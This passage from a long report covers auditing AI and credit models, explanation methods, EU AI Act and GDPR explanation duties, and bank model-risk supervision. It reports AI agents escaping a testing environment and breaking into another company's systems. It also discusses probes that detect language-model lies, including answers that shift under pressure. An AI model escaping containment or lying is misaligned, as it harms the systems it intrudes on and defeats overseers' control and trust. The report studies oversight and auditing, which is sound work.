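For lie detection, access and data could partly replace each other. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for a probe given 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the average AUC was 0.98. The value of access also depended on the model. Full access raised the AUC by 0.21 for Mistral's model but by only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

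These lie detectors worked much less well on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where the models lied by giving a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra training data often made the results worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor should not assume that a detector trained on lies a model was instructed to tell will catch lies that arise in other ways.

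The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to a real credit model. Some of the charts show the best of the 64 runs, so an auditor who can train only one probe should expect worse results, but better audit methods might achieve more with the same resources. The main finding, that an auditor needs different resources for different questions, is more likely to carry over than any particular trade-off between those resources. Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and compute together for each purpose.

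### The dispute over access

Goyal and colleagues use one investigation to show how limited an auditor's powers can be. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, conducted the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions, agreed on in advance, and could not query the main model involved in the breach. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

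More access to hidden layers would have solved only part of this. The investigators could not query the main model, so they could not test their own explanations of what it had done by changing the situation and running it again. The fixed questions also limited what they could investigate, and readers cannot judge how much the removed information mattered. Auditors of language models sometimes need more than a model's internals. In the hidden-objective audit, for example, access to the training data was very useful.

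Companies have reasons to resist opening a model to auditors, since this can expose trade secrets and personal data. Even ordinary query access can let outsiders work out features of the model, extract some of its training data or train an imitation of it. Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs at minimum. Some regard black-box access as a necessary starting point, others consider it too little for a rigorous audit, and others think the access needed depends on the audit's question. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues support the last view.

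One compromise is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with extensive access but is less independent. A larger group of outside auditors would be more independent but would usually see less. Where the law doesn't give outside auditors a right to see the model, they need other ways to check that a firm's answers are genuine.

### Checking answers without seeing the model

An auditor who already knows some of the right answers is harder to fool. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that give auditors different answers from the ones they give customers. Regulators often have to announce audits in advance, which gives a firm time to prepare. The paper mentions two cases involving Meta. In one, scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had provided. In the other, critics pointed to differences in how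 Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during a study. These discrepancies alone do not prove that Meta intended to deceive anyone.

The proposed test uses a private set of cases with known outcomes. Suppose the auditor has records of 500 men and 500 women and knows who repaid. The bank's real model approves 70% of the men and 50% of the women, and makes 150 mistakes in total. To make the approval rates look equal, the bank has to change at least 100 answers. If 80 of those answers were right and 20 were wrong, the number of mistakes rises to 210, and the error rate rises from 15% to 21%. An auditor who accepts an error rate of up to 18% would notice.

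If the auditor set this limit at 25%, the altered answers would pass, and if they set it at 14%, they would accuse an honest bank. A bank that had really equalised its approvals might also make more mistakes than the limit allows. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that an honest firm's model always stays within the limit, but a real auditor could not be sure of that.

The records must also stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the firm knows what the auditor will use to judge its answers, it can always find answers that appear both fair and honest, so a public dataset gives no protection against a determined firm. This is consistent with the finding that yes-or-no answers were useless for detecting altered responses, because the probes in that experiment had no independent record of the right answers.

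The auditor could check what the bank sent more directly by comparing it with the model's decisions from a second source, such as decision letters collected from customers or queries to the same model through another interface. Customers who volunteer their letters may not be typical, and their records may have changed since the decision. But if the two sources showed different decisions for an identical application under the same version of the model, the bank would have to explain why.

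Yadav and colleagues point out that, without outside evidence of this kind, an auditor cannot catch a firm that answers every query from a substitute model, no matter how many queries the auditor sends. They suggest that the firm could give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries. This would keep the weights hidden from the auditor, but someone would still have to confirm that the firm had handed over the right model.

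Cryptography could reduce the auditor's need to trust the bank. A zero-knowledge proof proves that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The bank could publish a digital fingerprint that commits it to one model, then prove that each answer came from that model without disclosing the weights. Yadav and colleagues propose combining such proofs with their audit method but leave this to future work. The proofs would show only that the bank had run the committed model on the stated inputs. To show that customers got the same treatment as the auditor, the bank would also have to supply proofs for its decisions about them.

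## What European Union law requires

What an auditor or a rejected applicant can find out depends largely on what the law requires the bank to disclose. Binding EU rules on AI came six years after the Commission's 2018 Communication. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 experts appointed by the Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which made "explicability" one of four ethical principles. The group accepted that developers cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases it suggested other measures, such as traceable data and audits. It thought the need for explanation should depend on how much harm a wrong output could do.

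The guidelines were voluntary. In 2021 the Commission proposed a regulation that set duties according to a system's risk. It did so partly because AI systems can be opaque, and the Commission's *AI Act* web page still gives the example of a job or benefits applicant who cannot tell whether a system treated them unfairly. The proposal required developers to make high-risk systems transparent to the organisations using them, but it gave the people affected no right to an explanation. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for one. The right is now Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024.

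### The dispute over data-protection law

The GDPR has had overlapping rules since 2018. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank, for example, can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the customer explicitly consents. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, the customer can contest the decision, give her side and ask for a human to intervene.

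Articles 13 to 15 also require the bank to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from the customer, Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, and Article 15 when the customer asks for access to her data.

Lawyers disagreed about whether this gave the customer a right to an explanation of why the bank refused her. Only Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the binding articles require only a general description of the system. They argued partly that Articles 13 and 14 apply when the bank obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain, and that Article 15 repeats their wording. Selbst and Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if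 it helps people use their rights. A customer can hardly contest a refusal if all she knows is that the bank considers income, debt and repayment history.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice largely settled the dispute on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that the company had given the customer too little information about the logic involved. When the customer tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

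The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of the result it reached about them. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, so that the customer can check the data and contest the decision.

Handing over a formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand either. A model's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The standard also applies to readable models, so a bank that used an additive model could not simply send the applicant its equation and curves. It would have to tell her, for example, that her £10,000 of debt raised her estimated risk above the cut-off.

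The Court suggested that a company might tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It did not require a particular explanation method. A company that follows the suggestion still has some freedom, since many counterfactuals may be true of the same person and the Court did not specify how to choose among them. However, the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is believable but false.

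Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Because this weighing has to happen case by case, the Court found that the GDPR did not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

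The right still applies only to solely automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rules just by buying scores from an agency and following them. But if a loan officer genuinely weighs the score against other evidence, the refusal may fall outside Article 22, even if the model strongly influenced it.

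### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not a human makes the final decision. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, which include credit scoring systems. These duties fall on either the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

| Article | Who owes what to whom | Does it require an explanation method? |
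|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider must identify, reduce and test for risks to the people affected | No |
| 11 and Annex IV | The provider must keep a technical file for authorities and certification bodies | No, but the file must describe the system's logic |
| 13 | The provider must give the deployer instructions and a system whose output it can interpret | No, but the instructions must describe any explanation features |
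| 14 | The provider must enable the deployer's staff to oversee the system | No, but it gives interpretation tools as an example |
| 74 | The provider must give national authorities documents, data and, in some cases, source code | No |
| 86 | The deployer must explain its decision to the person affected | Not by name, but a deployer with an opaque model will usually need one |
| 92 | The provider of a general-purpose model must give the EU's AI Office access for evaluations | No |

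### Duties of the provider

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. For a credit model, one threshold could be the largest acceptable difference between groups in wrongful refusals. An explanation method might help the provider learn why a model failed the test, but running the test requires only the model's outputs and the applicants' records.

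The same is true of the rules on bias. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for possible biases and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. This can involve comparing groups by ethnicity or health, using data that the GDPR protects especially strictly. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems. But nobody else may have access to the data, and the organisation must delete it after correcting the bias. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to repeat the bank's comparison on the same records.

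The technical file under Article 11 must show that the system complies with the Act. Annex IV requires it to cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises and the relevance of its different parameters. For a neural network with millions of parameters, a provider would probably describe the relevance of the inputs instead, for example by ranking them by their average SHAP scores over many applicants. Such a ranking could satisfy the wording of Annex IV but be of little use to the authority, because very different models can produce similar rankings, as they did in Jung and Bracke's comparison.

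Small firms could already use a simplified form for this file. The 2026 amendment also extends that option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act come closest to requiring explanation methods. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendment left both unchanged. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, "where applicable".

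The Act does not define "interpret", so Article 13 can be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, it requires an explanation in practice because nobody can interpret an opaque model's output without one. The words "where applicable" count against this reading, since they would be unnecessary if every high-risk system had to explain its outputs. On the weaker reading, a deployer can interpret an estimate if it knows what the number represents, how often it is wrong and for which groups. A provider could reasonably rely on the weaker reading until a court or the Commission rejects it.

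Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This is the clearest reference to explanation methods in these articles, but Article 14 mentions them only as an example.

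The provider must also help these staff stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An explanation tool might make this bias worse, since fuller explanations made people in the FCA's trial more confident but less accurate. A provider that adds explanations to comply with Article 14 should therefore test whether they help staff catch more errors.

### What authorities can demand

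Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the provider's documents and its training and testing data, as far as they need it for their tasks. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the documents and data have proved insufficient. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor.

Article 74 does not mention the model's weights. Source code without weights would show how the bank trained the model but would not let the supervisor run the finished version. Annex VII, which covers certification by outside bodies, expressly allows access to trained models and their parameters as a last resort, so the bank could argue that lawmakers deliberately left them out of Article 74. The supervisor could reply that the EU's general law on product checks already lets it demand technical data and access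 to embedded software.

Access to a model's internals matters more in some audits than in others. Goyal and colleagues found that it helped detect altered answers, so a supervisor has more reason to insist on seeing the weights if it suspects a bank of deception.

Article 92 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover a model's internal activations, which tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders need. But Article 92 does not require the provider to have such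 tools or to explain what the activations represent.

The 2026 amendment goes further for some AI systems. The new Article 75a lets the AI Office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This power covers many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Financial supervisors generally remain responsible for credit models that banks provide themselves. The amendment does not define "explanations", so a written account by an engineer might be enough.

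Companies can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. Bordt and colleagues fear that companies will pick the most convenient explanation, and the threat of a fine is a useful safeguard against this. But the AI Office would have to show that the chosen explanation was misleading, which is difficult when several are defensible.

### What the rejected applicant can ask for

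Article 86 of the AI Act, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site (*Article 86*), gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

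The applicant can use this right even if a loan officer made the final decision, which is its main advantage over the GDPR. However, it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an opinion arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because of the GDPR. Borrowers may also be able to rely on the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which is due to apply from 20 November 2026 and gives consumers a right to a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data. Article 86 is therefore likely to matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected with the help of an AI ranking than to a borrower.

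The deployer has to explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a refused loan, the bank might write that its model estimated a 27% chance of default, that a loan officer refused because the limit was 25%, and that the applicant's income, debts and short time with her employer were the main reasons for the estimate. If the model is additive, the bank can read these reasons directly from the calculation, but it would usually have to use an explanation method to find them in an opaque model.

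A bank might argue that "your estimated risk was above our limit" is enough, because the article refers to the main elements of the decision, not of the model's calculation. This argument would be weak, because the explanation has to be meaningful and the applicant could not use that sentence to find an error or contest the refusal. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling interprets a different law, but its reasoning about why people need explanations applies equally well here.

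### Scoring methods against the Act

A company that decides to use an explanation method has little official guidance on which to choose. To address this, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods against Article 86, Articles 13 and 14, and Article 11 with Annex IV. A legal expert on the team first identified the properties each provision requires. For Article 86, these were faithfulness, robustness and brevity. The team then rated each method's properties from 1 to 5 and combined the ratings, giving less weight to properties that the law only partly requires.

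For Article 86, with every rating divided by 5, the score is the average of three numbers:

- faithfulness = (no irrelevant features + no missing features) / 2
- robustness = (stability + 0.5 × resistance to manipulation) / 1.5
- brevity = use of few features

Four of the methods score as follows:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
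| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 and Annex IV (0.76). Methods that explain only single cases, such as LIME and DiCE, were not eligible for Article 11, because the technical file has to describe the system as a whole before anyone uses it.

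The main weakness is that the ratings are expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues then changed every one. The rankings stayed the same when the legal weights varied by up to 0.2, but this does not test the ratings, which are easier to dispute. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP gets full marks for faithfulness only when the calculation is exact. Its high stability rating also conflicts with the 2025 measurements on neural networks. Lowering its two faithfulness ratings from 5 to 4 and its stability rating from 4 to 2 would reduce its Article 86 score to 0.64, below Anchors and DiCE.

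The scoring also does not measure whether an explanation helps the person who receives it. SHAP ranks first, although unlike a counterfactual it does not reliably show what would have changed the decision, which is the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The comparison also excludes models that people can read directly, though such a model may be the simplest way for a lender to comply. Sovrano and colleagues rightly present the scores as a guide to promising methods and warn that they do not prove compliance.

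### What applies now

Most of the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. The 2026 amendment therefore postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

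The European Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Official Journal, which is the authoritative record. The two institutions signed it on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, three days after publication. Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives a different adoption date, 29 May 2026.

The missing standards matter because the Act's wording is so general. A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others, including those on risk management and transparency, were still in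 development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for how transparent a system must be for deployers to interpret its output.

The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers. Read literally, it means that a bank using a credit model today owes no explanation under Article 86, and will still owe none after December 2027 if it does not significantly change the model's design.

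The wording of Article 111 favours the reading that the exemption removes an applicant's right to an explanation from a deployer. She could object, with some force, that the amendment's recitals describe the exemption as a way to give providers more time. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those that screen welfare applications, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Until it is clearer whether Article 86 applies, a rejected borrower has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was solely automated, or under the consumer-credit rules if they cover her loan.

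## Explanation methods within risk management

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks but does not specify what role explanations should play. Banks already document, validate, monitor and review their models, a process known as model risk management, which resembles the cycle that organisations use for other kinds of risk.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) follows ISO 31000, an international standard. A simplified version of the cycle has five stages:

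1. Identify what could go wrong.
2. Measure how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do.
3. Treat the risk by avoiding, reducing, transferring or accepting it.
4. Monitor the system in use.
5. Review whether the measures worked, and repeat the cycle if the remaining risk is too high.

The EDPS defines the size of a risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, but its example chart does not strictly follow this formula. The chart rates any harm in the most severe class "very high", even if it is unlikely, and a very likely harm in the mildest class only "medium". A small chance that a bank's model systematically rejects one ethnic group could therefore outrank frequent small errors in the model's estimates.

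### One default model through the cycle

Suppose the bank wants to replace its additive model with boosted trees, which are often more accurate but harder to understand. The table shows how explanations could fit into each stage. The roles come mainly from *Guideline E-23*, the model-risk guideline of Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). The guideline does not prescribe particular explanations, so the ones in the table are only examples.

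| Stage | Explanation | Who checks it | Warning sign | Test it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Ranking of inputs by average SHAP score | Model owner and compliance staff | A high-ranking input with no clear link to repayment | Check for groups missing from the data |
| Measure | SHAP scores for cases the model got wrong | Reviewer who did not build the model | The same doubtful input behind many errors | Comparison of estimates with actual defaults, overall and by group |
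| Treat | New ranking after the repair | Approver | Another input taking over from a deleted one | Retest on new data |
| Monitor | Monthly count of the main reasons for refusals | Model owner and loan officers | One reason becoming much more common | Tracking of defaults and error rates |
| Review | Recalculated reasons for past refusals | Reviewer | Reasons that do not match the letters | New comparison with a simpler model |

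In the first ranking, the branch where a customer applied comes fourth, after income, debt and time with employer. Nobody can say why the branch should matter so much, so the compliance staff record it as a risk. The bank also has no repayment data for the people it refused, a separate problem that the ranking cannot reveal.

The reviewer tests the model on 2,000 loans from a later year. The average estimated default risk is 10%, so about 200 borrowers should have defaulted, but 290 did. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this kind of comparison "outcomes analysis". An explanation cannot replace this comparison, because even a wrong estimate can be explained.

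But explanations can help the reviewer find the cause. Many of the unexpected defaults are at one branch, and SHAP shows that the branch lowered those borrowers' estimated risk of default. The reviewer changes only the branch on 500 applications, and 60 of them cross the bank's cut-off. The branch had few defaults in the training data because most of its customers worked at a factory that has since closed.

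The developer deletes the branch column and retrains the model. Postcode then rises from ninth to fourth in the ranking, which suggests that the model now gets the same information from postcodes. The approver sends the model back, and the developer replaces both columns with the current local unemployment rate. The new ranking looks sensible, but the approver should still wait for a retest on loans the developer has not used. The bank could also have restricted the model's use or kept the additive model.

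Borrowers may take a year or more to default, so once a model is in use, explanations can warn of problems earlier than default data can. Suppose a short time with an employer is the main reason for 15% of refusals in January and 30% in March. More applicants may have changed jobs, or a new application form may have reset people's start dates. The model owner can check the original records to find out which happened. But stable reasons do not prove that the model is still accurate. If rising interest rates make all borrowers riskier, the model may keep producing the same estimates for the same reasons while defaults increase.

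A year later, the reviewer recalculates the reasons for 100 past refusals, and 12 do not match the letters. The model has not changed, so someone may have changed the SHAP baseline without recording it. The reviewer also trains a new additive model for comparison. If the new model is now just as accurate, the bank no longer has a good reason to use its current model, which is harder to understand. According to the Federal Reserve, internal auditors generally assess whether the whole process is rigorous and effective, rather than repeating the validation.

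### General guidance from NIST and the EDPS

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, January 2023) links explainable systems to easier debugging and monitoring and to more thorough documentation and audits. The experiments with planted faults support the link to debugging mainly when the developer already suspects the fault. The benefit for audits depends heavily on who produces the explanation, since a bank under audit can choose one that favors it.

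The EDPS calls interpretability and explainability a "sine qua non", an indispensable condition, for EU institutions that process personal data with AI. It argues that institutions need them to trust a system, identify errors and bias, detect misuse, check that the system's criteria match their goals, and make it auditable. Its guidance therefore lists an uninterpretable or unexplainable system as a risk in itself, which can arise when an institution is choosing a system to buy, testing it or using it.

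The measures it suggests are less demanding than "sine qua non" implies. Institutions would document the system, consider techniques such as LIME or SHAP, and analyze the system's outputs statistically. The documentation should cover the type of model and why the institution chose it, the source of the training data, accuracy for different groups, possible biases and other limitations. An institution could document nearly all of this for a complete black box.

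The EDPS is also too optimistic about LIME. It suggests that a LIME heatmap would help radiologists understand how a neural network diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. But if the network relied on signs of which hospital took the X-ray, as in the study by Zech and colleagues, a heatmap might not show radiologists how much those signs affected the diagnosis.

The EDPS states that the document is not a set of compliance guidelines. However, if an institution cannot reduce a planned system's risks by reasonable means, it has to look for a different solution and consult the EDPS.

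### What banks' model-risk rules imply

Explainability was the AI issue that financial firms discussed most with their regulators, according to a 2025 industry survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. Their BIS paper, which gives the authors' own views, reviews model-risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple of the guidelines mentioned explainability by name, but many of their provisions implied it:

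- Boards and senior managers should understand models well enough to challenge them.
- Documentation should cover a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations.
- Validators who did not build the model should assess whether its design is sound.
- Staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the outputs make no sense.

A bank would struggle to meet these expectations with a model nobody could explain. Other parts of the routine, such as comparing estimates with actual defaults, need only the model's outputs and the bank's records.

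The international rules for models that calculate banks' capital also require "plausible and intuitive" results. Dutch supervisors, whom Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, point out that an AI model's results may be unintuitive but more accurate than a traditional model's. A reviewer who rejected every surprising pattern would lose some of that accuracy. But some surprising patterns are dangerous, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, so the reviewer has to investigate why each one exists.

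Explanation methods can help with this, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations, several of which follow from how the methods calculate their scores. The last column applies them to the bank:

| Limitation | Meaning | Consequence for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | An explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output | The reviewer may approve the model because of reasoning it does not use |
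| Instability | A small change in the input can greatly change the explanation | Two similar applicants may receive different reasons |
| Inability to generalise | An explanation may not hold for a wider population | A ranking based on city borrowers may be wrong for rural ones |
| No ground truth | No universally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | The bank has no agreed pass mark |
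| Misleading interpretations | A misleading explanation can look plausible | A sensible refusal letter does not prove that the model is sound |

The guidelines also require banks to rate how risky each model is, and to check riskier models more often and more thoroughly. The rating depends on how the bank uses the model, how complex it is, how uncertain its inputs and assumptions are, and how it could affect customers. The UK's guidelines explicitly count a lack of explainability towards complexity. An opaque lending model will therefore probably get a high rating and face the strictest requirements, including the ones that are hardest to meet without explainability, a result that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call "somewhat ironic".

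Checking opaque models more thoroughly is reasonable. But if the extra checks are mainly explanations, the bank will rely most on explanation methods for the models they explain least reliably. More testing on later loans or unusual applications would give the reviewer evidence that does not share the methods' weaknesses.

Models from outside vendors are even harder to check, because the bank may not have the code or training data. Japan's guidelines allow a bank to validate such a model using the best information available, if necessary. The guidelines in the United Arab Emirates are stricter and treat a vendor's model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it.

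### Accepting less explainable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that, for critical decisions, supervisors could require inherently explainable models, or at least sufficiently informative explanation methods for black boxes. A bank might need several methods, because different audiences need different explanations. Developers might also have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in various scenarios.

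A more consequential proposal is a waiver for some models that do not fully meet the explainability standard. The model's performance would have to be "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones, and it could fall only slightly short of the standard. The bank would also need safeguards, which could include:

- frequent tests, some by third parties, of whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable
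- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stronger human oversight and controls on data
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if a flaw appears

Supervisors would find it hard to judge whether a model falls only slightly short on explainability, because there is no accepted way to measure it. Performance is easier to compare, and many credit models might fail the performance part of the test, because additive models are often competitive on tabular data.

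Pérez-Cruz and colleagues see a harder case in models for regulatory capital, the minimum cushion a bank must hold against losses. Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has already used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. A model that underestimates risk could leave a bank with too little capital. Banning complex models would avoid this risk but would also discourage banks from developing better ones. As a compromise, supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk and lending, or apply a stricter output floor.

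An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement below the result of a standard formula. In a simplified example, the formula gives £100 million and the bank's model gives £60 million. A 70% floor would raise the requirement to £70 million, and an 85% floor would raise it to £85 million. The floor limits the damage from a faulty model even if nobody can explain the model.

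The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published similar options in July 2025, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. The IAIS expects supervisors to require meaningful explanations of AI outcomes, particularly when these materially affect customers or an insurer's solvency. Insurers could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. Another option is to deploy a complex system only with explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME. If the risks are high or the tools have limitations, insurers could consider simpler models instead.

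A supervisor can easily check whether an insurer has such a tool, but an insurer can run SHAP on a faulty model and still meet the condition. The IAIS also gives an example SHAP explanation for a customer, which attributes 40% of the influence on a premium to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location. These figures look exact, but they could change if the insurer used a different baseline or grouped its data differently.

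### What national supervisors have changed

The United States has moved away from explicit checks on explainability. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and a third banking agency replaced their main model-risk guidance from 2011. The OCC also withdrew its model-risk handbook, as announced in its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The handbook's 2021 edition had directed examiners to assess whether banks' risk ratings took explainability into account, and had expected banks to determine whether a model that was hard to evaluate was explainable enough for its use.

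The new guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, suggesting that for some models, these measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the design. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

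US supervisors still regard opaque models as a problem. An OCC report lists "lack of explainability" among the governance challenges of more advanced AI, as quoted in the law firm Goodwin's summary, *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a language-model agent that assesses loan applications. The OCC (2026) has since issued a separate framework for examiners, which uses the name "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. The framework suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank gives them and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments could therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

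State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

Canada has moved in the opposite direction. Financial institutions asked for more guidance on explainability during the consultation on Guideline E-23, and OSFI added it at several stages of a model's life. From 1 May 2027, OSFI expects institutions to consider how explainable a new AI model needs to be and to set requirements that may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers may confirm that the outputs are appropriately explainable, and institutions should communicate explanations to the right people when they deploy the model.

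OSFI does not require a particular explanation method. It also allows a bank to approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank has compensating measures or can justify using the model. This could allow something like the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, but without their condition that the model must clearly outperform simpler ones.

Under its May 2023 model-risk principles, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. The Bank of England noted in 2025 that complex AI models may update themselves as new data arrives. After an update, an explanation that a reviewer approved earlier may no longer describe the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors need to specify what counts as a change to such a model, because a change can trigger a new round of checks.

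Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued AI guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and firms can adapt their approach to their level of risk. Fintech News Singapore reported that the November 2025 draft listed transparency and explainability among the controls for an AI system's life cycle. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the rules on oversight start in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls in October 2028.

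Firms in Singapore also remain accountable for AI from third parties, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agentic AI needs further guidance.

These documents differ both in their force and in how much they expect from explanations:

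| Source | Status | Role of explanations |
|---|---|---|
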